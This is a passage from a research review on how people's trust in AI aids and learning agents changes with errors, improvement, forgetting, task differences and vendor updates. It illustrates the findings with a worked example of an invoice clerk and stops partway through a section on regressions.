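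Trust and behaviour can also recover at different speeds. In the *Interacting with fallible AI* experiment, people worked with an AI that performed well, then made errors, then performed well again. Joint performance and self-reported reliance on the AI returned to their original levels, but reported trust did not. In the X-ray experiments by Rieger and colleagues, by contrast, trust also recovered.

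The cases people see may explain some of these disagreements. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which clinicians judged an AI's advice on 21 imaginary patients. Their trust declined over one series of cases and held fairly steady over another. They also rated incorrect advice lower even before receiving feedback on it, presumably because some of it looked wrong to them. An order effect found with one set of cases may therefore partly reflect which errors were obvious and when they appeared.

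### Why trust in an improving aid might fall

The hardest result to explain is the decline in trust among people whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. If they had kept a plain average of its results, their trust would have risen, because every block after the first was better than the average so far. Anchoring doesn't explain the decline either. A person who gives the first block extra weight will trust the aid too little for too long, but her trust should still rise slowly. Anchoring fits the 2025 experiment better, because the group that started with the worse aid in that experiment had lower trust throughout.

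Trust could fall because expectations were disappointed. Suppose everyone begins with a trust of 0.8 and follows the Beta model, the rule that keeps running counts of successes and failures. The next table shows trust after each block with the improving aid under three assumptions. The starting expectation counts as much as 10 trials in the first two columns of trust values and as much as 200 in the last.

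| Block | Aid's reliability | Expectation worth 10 trials | Same, with failures counting double | Expectation worth 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Trust ends lower than it began under all three assumptions, so unmet expectations can explain an overall decline. But if the expectation is weak, trust falls sharply in the first block and then rises, even when failures count double. The decline lasts for half the experiment only if the expectation is very firm, and even then trust recovers afterwards. An expectation as firm as 200 trials is hard to reconcile with Guo and Yang's finding that most people's trust changes a lot early on. It might be more plausible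 when people get no feedback, since they have less reason to revise their initial expectation if they can't tell whether the aid was right.

Lack of feedback explains why people's trust responded weakly, but not why it fell. If people judged the aid by how often it agreed with them, an improving aid should have seemed somewhat better over time. Tiredness from 300 trials of a dull task also seems unlikely to explain the fall, because people whose aid started at 70% presumably got just as tired, and their trust rose.

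Love and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for why trust failed to recover. In an experiment they discuss, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people received either accurate or inaccurate advice at first, then advice of average quality. Those who started with accurate advice reduced the weight they gave it by more than those who started with inaccurate advice increased it. Love and colleagues point out that a single bad recommendation will surprise someone who thinks an adviser is accurate, while a good one won't surprise someone who thinks an adviser is erratic, because even erratic advisers are sometimes right. In the Dalhousie task, an aid that guesses at random is right on half of all trials, so a correct recommendation does little to show that it has stopped guessing. A long run of correct recommendations would show this, but only to someone who was still paying attention.

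There may be a threshold of usefulness below which people stop paying attention to an aid. An aid that is right half the time on a two-choice task provides no information, and a person who discovers this has good reason to ignore it. She may then miss any later improvement. Wickens and Dixon estimate that automation may harm performance when its reliability is below about 70%. This fits the results of Rittenberg and colleagues, whose improving aid gained trust when it started at 70% reliability but not when it started at 50%.

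But the 70% threshold is unlikely to be a fixed property of human trust. When a person and an aid disagree on a two-choice question, and she has no other clue, she should follow the aid only if it is more accurate than she is. The threshold is therefore 70% for someone who is right 70% of the time unaided, 55% for a novice who is right 55% of the time, and 90% for an expert who is right 90% of the time.

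The group whose aid started at 70% doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold either. That aid was more reliable on average than the one that started at 50%, made fewer early errors and was less likely to disappoint people, so we would also expect people to trust it more if anchoring or unmet expectations explained the results. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the difficulty of the images while keeping the aid's schedule the same. If the threshold depends on people's own accuracy, an aid that starts at 60% and improves should gain trust when the images are so hard that people are right only 55% of the time, but not when people are right 80% of the time.

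Experiments could also show how long a first impression lasts by giving two groups different aids at first and identical ones afterwards. In one of the ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 decisions for one group and 60% for the other, and then on 75% of the next 80 for both. Under their slow error-correction rule, with a learning rate of 0.02 (within the range they estimated), two people, one from each group, who started with the same expectation of the aid's accuracy would differ by about 17 percentage points after the first 40 decisions and about 3 points after the next 80. On this account, a bad first week would affect a clerk's opinion of her agent for some time, but the effect would mostly wear off if she kept looking at its results.

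## Agents that people know to be learning

A bad first week might lower the clerk's trust less if she knows her agent is still learning. She could treat its errors as a beginner's mistakes and keep checking its results until it improves. But she could also conclude that the vendor has sold her firm an unfinished product. Researchers have studied how people react by showing them an agent's improvement, describing it to them, and having them teach the agent.

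### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. They give the example of a driver who takes a detour to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would think little of the mistake if the detour had been their own idea, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that had suggested it. In their experiments, people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer it.

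Psychologists still report this double standard. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, start from earlier findings that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. However, Rieger and colleagues found no double standard in their X-ray experiments. Their participants kept working with the AI after its errors, whereas most evidence on algorithm aversion comes from one-shot decisions, according to *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*. People may judge an algorithm's errors harshly at first and less harshly later.

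Participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were much better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes that an algorithm cannot learn will expect it to repeat its errors. If this belief causes algorithm aversion, evidence that an algorithm learns should reduce the aversion.

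### Watching an adviser improve

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 452 people online. Participants imagined managing a call centre and forecast the number of calls on a given day from six clues, such as the day of the week and recent sales. They made eight practice forecasts and learned the true number after each. On the ninth, which could earn them a bonus, they made an estimate, saw an adviser's and then revised their own.

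Berger and colleagues described the adviser to participants as either an industry expert or prediction software. They had written its errors in advance, so it did not actually learn. Some participants saw the adviser's estimate only on the ninth forecast, while others also saw its estimates during practice. For half of those who saw the practice estimates, the adviser's error stayed at around 5.5%. For the rest, it fell from 12% in the first round to 7.8% in the second, then more slowly to 4.5% in the eighth. The table shows the average weight that participants gave to the adviser's final estimate, where 0% means ignoring it and 100% means adopting it.

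| Adviser | Not seen in practice | Seen with steady errors | Seen with shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the steady software gave it much less weight than people who had never seen it perform (p < 0.01). People gave significantly more weight to software with shrinking errors than to the steady software (p < 0.05), although the improving software's average error in practice was higher, at 6.3% against 5.5%.

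The results for human experts support the explanation that Berger and colleagues prefer, which is that people already assume a human can learn but need to see it in software. Participants could instead have favoured the improving software because they gave recent rounds extra weight, since its error was smaller than the steady software's average from the fifth round onwards. But the same habit should also have favoured the improving human expert, and people gave that expert slightly less weight than the steady one.

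The size of the effect is very uncertain. Improvement raised the weight people gave to the software's advice by 33 percentage points more than it raised the weight they gave to the human expert's, but the standard error was 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 64 points. The standard errors also imply that individual weights had a standard deviation of around 0.7, so some weights must have been far outside the range from 0 to 1. This can happen when someone's first estimate is very close to the advice. Berger and colleagues deliberately kept these values, so a few extreme answers could have moved the averages.

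Even so, the result differs from the ball-catching game and the Dalhousie experiments, in which improving agents gained little trust. Improvement is easier to see in numerical forecasts than in right and wrong answers, because a person can notice within two rounds that an error has shrunk from 12% to 7.8%. The software also became useful quickly. In its fourth round, its error reached 5.5%, the average for people in an earlier test, whereas the Dalhousie aid that began at 50% took at least 50 trials to become useful.

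### Telling people that an agent learns

A vendor could also tell the clerk that its agent learns. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, report seven studies of such descriptions. They first checked what people assume about an algorithm's ability to learn. In one study, 200 participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had assessed people's personalities correctly 80% of the time. Participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist more, but by a smaller margin (4.99 against 4.62).

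Reich and colleagues then gave some participants a reason to think the algorithm learned. In most of these studies they showed a record of rising success, and in two they used the words "machine learning". The participant numbers in the table count everyone in each study, including people who judged a human instead of the algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Suggestion of learning | Measure | Without it | With it |
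|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing personality | 400 | Rising record | Trust in algorithm, 1 to 7 | 4.48 | 5.00 |
| Assessing personality | 300 | Rising record | Chose algorithm over psychologist | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| Matching couples | 400 | Rising record | Trust in algorithm, 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 4.99 |
| Matching couples | 400 | "Machine learning", with explanation | Trust in algorithm, 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 5.05 |
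| Judging art | 200 | "Machine learning" only | Chose algorithm over own judgement | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| Selecting art | 800 | Rising record | Preference for algorithm, 0 to 100 | 41.0 | 47.7 |

The two rows on matching couples come from the same study. The gains in trust were about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and about a quarter of one in the last row. A rising record made no difference to trust in a psychologist (4.97 against 4.96).

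Some of these comparisons are less fair than they look. In the personality studies, the rising record was 60% correct in the first three months, 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Taken literally, these are running totals, so if the algorithm assessed the same number of people each month, it was right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year. The comparison group read only that an algorithm was right 80% of the time. A careful reader should therefore have trusted the improving algorithm more because its latest results were better, whether or not she expected it to keep learning. Most participants probably didn't work this out, since the same figures gave the psychologist no advantage.

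The study of art selection avoids this problem. The improving algorithm's picks sold 55% of the time two years earlier, 60% the next year and 65% in the current year, while the other algorithm's picks sold 65% of the time throughout. People preferred the improving algorithm even though its overall record was worse and its latest result no better. But the effect was small, and people still leaned slightly toward a human curator, with an average of 47.7 on a scale where 50 means no preference.

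The words "machine learning" had a larger effect on choices, although participants who judged art had no information about accuracy. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports similar results from five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money on financial or health tasks. Participants used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without one, and the difference grew once the advice became accurate enough. Reich and colleagues did not ask participants in their own label-only study whether they thought the algorithm could learn, so the label may have worked partly by sounding advanced.

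The label is also ambiguous. Berger and colleagues distinguish systems that learn only before release from those that continue learning in use, and a vendor could truthfully describe either as machine learning. Even if the clerk knows that her agent is still learning, she can't tell from the label how good it is today. The label should lead her to give the agent's old results less weight and look for new ones sooner.

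### Teaching a robot that forgets

Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, studied people's trust in a robot that actually learned. Sixty students each taught a one-armed robot to recognise 25 household objects, five in each of five sessions held about six days apart on average. They put an object in front of its camera, typed a name for it on a tablet and saved as many pictures as they liked. The robot announced that it was learning. The students then asked it to find objects from that session or earlier ones, and it pointed to its choice. If it was wrong, they could teach it again.

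Each student's robot used one of three learning methods, with 20 students for each method. Fine-tuning trained a neural network only on the new session's pictures. This changed parameters the network had used to recognise earlier objects, so the robot forgot much of what it had learned. Centroid-based learning used a fixed network to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its features. It grouped similar pictures of an object, stored the average of each group, and identified a new picture by finding the closest stored averages. New objects added averages without changing the old ones. Joint training kept the pictures from every session and retrained the network on all of them each time.

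After every session, the students completed a six-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The table gives approximate accuracy for all three methods and average trust for fine-tuning.

| Session | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: trust | Centroid-based: accuracy | Joint training: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.52 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.92 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.66 | 50% | 45% |
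| 4 | 25% | 1.75 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.51 | 50% | 45% |

Trust in the forgetful robot fell by a full point, and students' ratings of its competence and usability fell too. Trust fell less with centroid-based learning, from 3.07 to 2.63 between the first and fourth sessions, and did not change significantly with joint training.

The fall in trust within the fine-tuning group is better evidence about forgetting than the difference between groups, because the groups already differed after the first session. Trust was then 0.55 points lower with fine-tuning than with centroid-based learning, although both robots were right about half the time and neither had anything to forget yet. Ayub and colleagues also compared sessions as if different students had rated each one, so they may have missed some changes in trust, as Holland and Neyedli may have.

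Students did not trust the robot very much with any of the methods. Their average trust over all sessions was 2.48, below the middle of the scale. Their low trust was reasonable, given how often the robots were wrong. The centroid-based and joint-training methods had exceeded 90% accuracy with standard datasets or when researchers did the teaching, but the students showed the robot only four or five pictures of each object on average.

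Students also gave the robots little credit for knowing more objects. If the centroid-based robot recognised half of everything it had been taught, it knew two or three objects after the first session and twelve or thirteen after the fifth. By that count, its competence grew about fivefold, but its success rate stayed the same and trust did not rise. The success rate is the right measure for judging whether the robot will find the next object, but the number of objects it knows matters more when deciding whether teaching it is worthwhile.

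Students could notice forgetting only if they tested the robot on objects it had learned earlier. In later sessions, many people with the fine-tuned robot tested mostly new objects, and in their tests it was about as accurate as the centroid-based robot. Suppose that it recognised half of the newest five objects and none of the other twenty. If half of a student's tests used the newest five, she would see an accuracy of 25%, but a test of all 25 objects would give 10%. The clerk could likewise miss forgetting if her agent learned to handle courier bills but forgot how to handle an insurance bill that arrives once a year.

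### Why teaching might build trust

Other research suggests that teaching can increase trust. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, describe how people teach a robot by telling it what to do or evaluating what it did. Teachers chose between these methods based on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their own developing trust in it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, then tested whether interactive teaching affects trust and concluded that it can restore and build trust even when the robot learns imperfectly.

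Chi and Malle's results may differ from those of Ayub and colleagues because the robots made different kinds of errors. A robot that learns imperfectly can still make progress, and each correct answer then rewards the teacher's effort, whereas a robot that forgets loses what she taught it. The teaching also differed. Chi and Malle are interested in robots that learn social skills, and their teachers could respond to the robot's actions with instructions or evaluations. The students who taught Ayub's robot could only name objects and save more pictures.

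A teacher may blame herself for a robot's errors and keep trusting it if she thinks she taught it badly, but hold the same errors against it more if she thinks she taught it well. The students in Ayub and colleagues' study had little way of knowing how well they had taught the robot, because it did not tell them how many pictures it needed. The researchers suggest adding this information. None of their four questionnaires measured whom the students held responsible, so the study can't show whether blame affected trust.

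People who teach an agent may also like having control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three studies in which people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirms this, but reports that letting people influence an algorithm's inputs helps less than letting them change its output. The clerk does both when she corrects a budget, because she fixes today's entry and gives the agent something to learn from. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing clerks whose corrections teach the agent with clerks whose corrections only fix the entry.

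Trust can in turn affect what the agent learns. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) notes that people adapt their teaching to the learner's performance, whereas many learning methods treat variation in human feedback as noise. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023) concludes that the usual tightly controlled tests are inadequate because real users teach in many ways. If the clerk loses trust in her agent and stops correcting it, the agent will stop improving and her low opinion of it will remain accurate.

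The students in Ayub's study did not give up in this way. They showed the forgetful robot an average of 5.2 pictures of each object, compared with 4.4 for the centroid-based robot and 4.8 for the joint-training one. But they had agreed to attend five sessions, whereas a clerk processing invoices can stop teaching at any time.

### When an error seems temporary

People probably see an agent's error as more temporary if the agent starts improving soon afterwards. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in which the participant had to leave a warm spot before each gust of cold wind. An agent that learned from scratch in every five-minute trial vibrated a controller when it predicted a gust. When the gusts came at regular intervals, one version of the agent gave useful warnings after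 the second gust, while the other needed six or seven of about fifteen. The participant soon began to wait for the faster learner's signal but relied on his own timing with the slower one, although its predictions eventually became more accurate. He was the only participant and a member of the research team, so the pilot is only suggestive evidence that early interactions matter.

Reich and colleagues cite research showing that observers forgive people who learn from a mistake but doubt those who keep making it. The clerk has good reason to apply the same standard to an agent that is supposed to learn. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the agent learns from her corrections. If it does, it will get the next invoice right 90% of the time for a supplier whose invoices she has corrected; if it doesn't, 40%. A correct answer on that invoice should raise her estimate of the chance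 that it learns to 69%, and another error should lower it to 14%. An error on an invoice from a supplier she has never corrected should not change her estimate, as long as that error is equally likely whether or not the agent learns from corrections.

An error on something the agent used to get right may damage trust the most, because it suggests that even successful teaching won't last. Berger's software could not make such errors, since its accuracy improved in every round. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that performance can drop temporarily in real machine learning, and they don't know how badly an agent can start before people give up on it.

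Even if the clerk is right that an error is temporary, she should not accept the agent's next proposal without checking it unless its current chance of being right is above 90%. What she expects the agent to learn matters instead when she decides whether to keep correcting it. If it eventually reaches 95%, correcting errors later will take her an average of two and a half minutes per invoice, compared with five minutes for checking, which saves 100 minutes a week on 40 invoices. If it levels off at 85%, later corrections will average seven and a half minutes per invoice, so she will have to keep checking every one.

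## Judging an agent on tasks it has not yet been seen to do

An agent that has learned to process courier bills may next receive an invoice for office repairs, which the clerk has never seen it handle. She has to reason from the tasks she has seen it do, and can consider how similar the new task is, how hard it seems and how good the agent is in general. This works well for judging a junior accountant, but it can go wrong with software if the tasks it does badly differ from those a person finds hard.

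### Similar tasks and harder tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust carries over from one task to another. Their 32 participants watched a real robot pick up objects and move around a mock flat, and a simulated self-driving car drive and park. Participants first sorted each machine's 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and rated the three again.

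After the robot's demonstrations, participants' trust in a task of the same type differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. Trust in the other type of task also changed, but by less. Scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated very strongly with trust in tasks like the demonstrated ones (0.93 to 0.94) and less strongly with trust in tasks of the other type (0.5 to 0.6).

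Success also seemed to carry over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. After the car succeeded at a task, participants' trust in it for an easier task differed from their trust in it for the demonstrated task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. But participants probably trusted the car with easy tasks from the start, so part of this difference may have existed before the demonstration. Failure seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

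Soh and colleagues then built models that predict a separate level of trust for each task. The inputs are a short description of each task and the successes or failures the person has seen. The model turns the description into 50 numbers that reflect the meanings of its words, and reduces these to a point in a three-dimensional space. The closer two tasks are in this space, the more similar the model takes them to be:

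similarity = exp(−distance²)

In the simplest version, a first success raises the demonstrated task's score by some amount, and every other task's score by that amount multiplied by its similarity to the demonstrated task. If picking up a can has a similarity of 0.8 to picking up a bottle, a first success with the bottle raises the can's score 80% as much as the bottle's. An S-shaped curve then converts each score into trust between 0 and 1. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why trust spreads more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Another version therefore starts with imaginary past successes and failures, which represent what people expect before they see the robot do anything. A third adds a neural network that adjusts each update.

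The researchers tested the models on people and tasks that they had left out of the training data. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people: household | New people: driving | New tasks: household | New tasks: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One level of trust for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
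| Trust by task, with starting expectations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Same, with neural adjustment | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Letting trust change at all reduced the error by 0.06 to 0.08, and the best task-based model reduced it by a further 0.02 to 0.06. However, the model uses only the similarity between task descriptions. After simulated observations of a robot avoiding obstacles but failing to pick up a lemon, it sensibly predicted trust of only 0.61 for picking up a banana, but predicted an unreasonably high 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

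### How one success can raise trust in the wrong task

People also apply a general opinion of an agent to all its tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This general opinion may depend little on how well the agent performs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) examined how descriptions of a language model's capability affect users' impressions, and concluded that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance.

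Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a model of how people combine a general opinion with a sense of difficulty. The person assumes that an agent has a single level of ability and that a more able agent does at least as well on every task. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Standardised school tests rest on similar assumptions. The person goes wrong by judging how hard a task is for an AI from how hard it is for people:

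perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Human projection is Dreyfuss and Raux's term for the tendency to judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for people. The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0, where a person knows which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where she relies entirely on which tasks are hard for people.

Suppose the firm gives its agent two new jobs: finding the right budget in a contract written in Finnish, which the clerk can't read, and counting the crates in a photograph of a delivery. As with invoices, checking takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes fifty. The clerk thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects it to find counting the crates easier either way.

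| | Finnish contracts | Crate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate she expects from a strong agent | 80% | 98% |
| Success rate she expects from a weak agent | 20% | 70% |
| Her estimate at first | 50% | 84% |
| Her estimate after one correct contract | 68% | 92% |
| Agent's actual success rate | 95% | 40% |

One correct contract raises the chance that the agent is strong from 50% to 80%. Her estimate for crates therefore rises above 90%, so she stops checking them. She loses an average of 30 minutes on each unchecked count, whereas checking it would take five. She still checks the contracts, although she would lose only two and a half minutes on average by accepting each one unchecked.

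If she had seen a wrong crate count first, she would have made the opposite mistake. Her estimate of the chance that the agent is strong would have fallen to 6%, and her estimate for contracts to 24%. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but she assumes that success at one job is evidence about the other. If she treated the jobs as unrelated, the correct contract would leave her estimate for crates at 84%, and she would keep checking the crate counts and soon discover the errors.

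### What people infer from an AI's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested for human projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People got 67% right, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. They asked 911 participants to try ten problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The estimates fell from about 90% on the problems that were easiest for people to 65% on the hardest, although ChatGPT's success rate was around 80% throughout. Another 222 people made estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply.

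Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their forecast for another, which was always hard. A success on one of the hardest problems raised the forecast by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, and a failure on one of the hardest lowered it by about 5 points less than a failure on one of the easiest. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that similarity may explain some of this, since a hard problem resembles the hard problem participants were forecasting.

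In a later experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the AI only the harder problems. Some participants saw the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and others saw it as a black box.

| Final decision | Morgan | Black box |
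|---|---|---|
| AI for harder problems only | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |

According to the theory, someone who projects completely should never settle on using the AI for only one kind of problem. Most people did so even with Morgan, so they projected only partially, if at all. The comparison involved only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people.

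They also found that people judge an error partly by how human it seems. They showed 905 current or expectant parents unhelpful answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers misread the question in an understandable way, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. Others were further off, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds equally useless, but the stranger errors reduced trust 75% more.

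Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to change it.

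A small language model was trained on these judgements to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, would barely change how well people expect the agent to do arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to score eight AI models by how well they matched people's expectations. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) if people used a model whenever they were at least 50% confident in it, but the worst (0.379) if they required 99%. The ranking at 99% is weak evidence, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the researchers estimated them from 500 pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident,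 on average, that each model would get those questions right.

The paper also gives an example of how a better model can lead to worse decisions. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic, it makes no mistakes. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics and use it equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong. It still gives more right answers in total than the first, so people are worse off only if errors do enough harm, as they would with the clerk's costs.

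### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a model released in 2025 or 2026. The results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are now dated, and people's expectations may also have changed as they gained experience with AI. Newer studies show that tasks can still differ in difficulty for people and machines. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on adding numbers but 27.2% on counting zeros, which economists had treated as the less demanding task. Some models may have scored well above that average. The next release may count zeros perfectly, so a list of known weaknesses soon goes out of date.

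More accurate models may also make errors that people find harder to predict. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people got 71% of everyday reasoning questions right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers matched people's less closely than those of some less accurate models.

How difficult people find a task is still some guide to how difficult an agent will find it, at least for language processing. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of language-processing task and language. Tasks that were easier for people tended to be easier for the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, and 0.47 for GPT-5.

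Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks do. They showed 577 adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did, however, lower participants' stated expectations of AI more.

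This result may be consistent with human projection. In the mathematics experiment, the difficulty of a failed problem changed forecasts by at most about 5 percentage points, which would be worth 2.5 cents of a 50-cent reward. The diagram experiment was not precise enough to rule out a difference that small. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind strange errors less when the pattern is easy to see, and their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty.

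The clerk might ask the agent to explain itself, but this could make her more confident without improving her predictions of what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Asking the agent which tasks it will fail may not help either. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that even GPT-5 could not reliably predict its own failures. The clerk would learn more from a few trial runs on the new task, with answers she can check.

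### When the agent has just learned something

Dreyfuss and Raux extend their theory to an AI that improves over time. They conclude that people who assume AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do will start using it too late and then use it for too much. Suppose an AI is equally good at the easier and harder problems in their experiment, and its success rate gradually rises from zero. People should give it the harder problems once it passes 23%, and the easier ones once it passes 78%. But someone who believes that a single ability determines success on both kinds, and sees equal numbers of each, might compare the AI's overall success rate with the human average of 50.5%. She would then give it no problems until it passed that level, and all of them afterward. The experiments all used an AI with constant skill, so they did not test this prediction.

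An agent that learns may also improve on one task without improving on others. Suppose the clerk's corrections raise her agent's success rate on courier bills from 50% to 95%. Its success rate on other invoices could rise, fall or stay the same.

| | Courier bills | Software licences | Repair invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| After, if the skill spreads | 95% | 80% | 95% |
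| After, if it stays local | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| After, if it displaces an old skill | 95% | 60% | 50% |

The courier bills look the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from them which case she is in. If she reasons from a single ability, she will trust the agent more with every kind of invoice, which is right only if the skill has spread. So she needs to know what the agent learned as well as how much it improved.

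How the agent learns gives the clerk a clue about whether learning from one kind of invoice will affect its work on others. A stored note about one courier probably won't affect repair invoices, but retraining can change the agent's answers to anything. Ayub and colleagues' robot, for example, forgot old objects after fine-tuning. To learn more, the clerk has to check other kinds of invoice. Five correct repair invoices in a row are about 19 times as likely if the agent is still right 90% of the time as if its accuracy has fallen to 50%. For similarly strong evidence that the skill has spread to software licences, she would need about ten correct licence invoices in a row.

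Researchers have tested whether people generalise from an agent's performance on one task to another, and whether they notice improvement on a single task, but apparently not whether they can predict which other tasks a newly learned skill will carry over to. Soh and colleagues programmed their robot's successes and failures in advance. Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer at a time from a model that wasn't learning. The students in Ayub and colleagues' study taught robots that did learn, but tested them only on objects they had taught, so the students never had to predict how the robots would do on unfamiliar ones.

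An experiment could show two groups the agent's recent successes on courier bills, but let only one group see that it had failed at such bills before the clerk corrected it. Both groups would then predict the agent's performance on licences and repairs. If the two groups made the same predictions, the people who saw the agent learn would be treating a newly taught skill as general ability.

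## What happens to trust when a deployed system is updated

Correcting an invoice agent on courier bills may make it worse at repair invoices. A vendor update can make it worse at any kind of invoice overnight. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong is called a regression. Even if the new version is more accurate overall, a few regressions can make it worse to work with, because the clerk has spent months learning which of the old version's answers to check.

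### How a better agent can cost the clerk more time

Suppose the old version gets 80 of every 100 invoices right, and the 20 it gets wrong are the ones from foreign suppliers. The clerk has noticed this, so she checks those 20 and accepts the rest. The vendor then builds two possible replacements, A and B, which each get 90 right. As before, a check takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes fifty.

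| | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Of the old version's 80 right answers, still right | – | 72 | 80 |
| Errors on foreign invoices, which she checks | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Errors on domestic invoices, which she accepts | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Time lost if her habits stay the same | 100 minutes | 500 minutes | 100 minutes |

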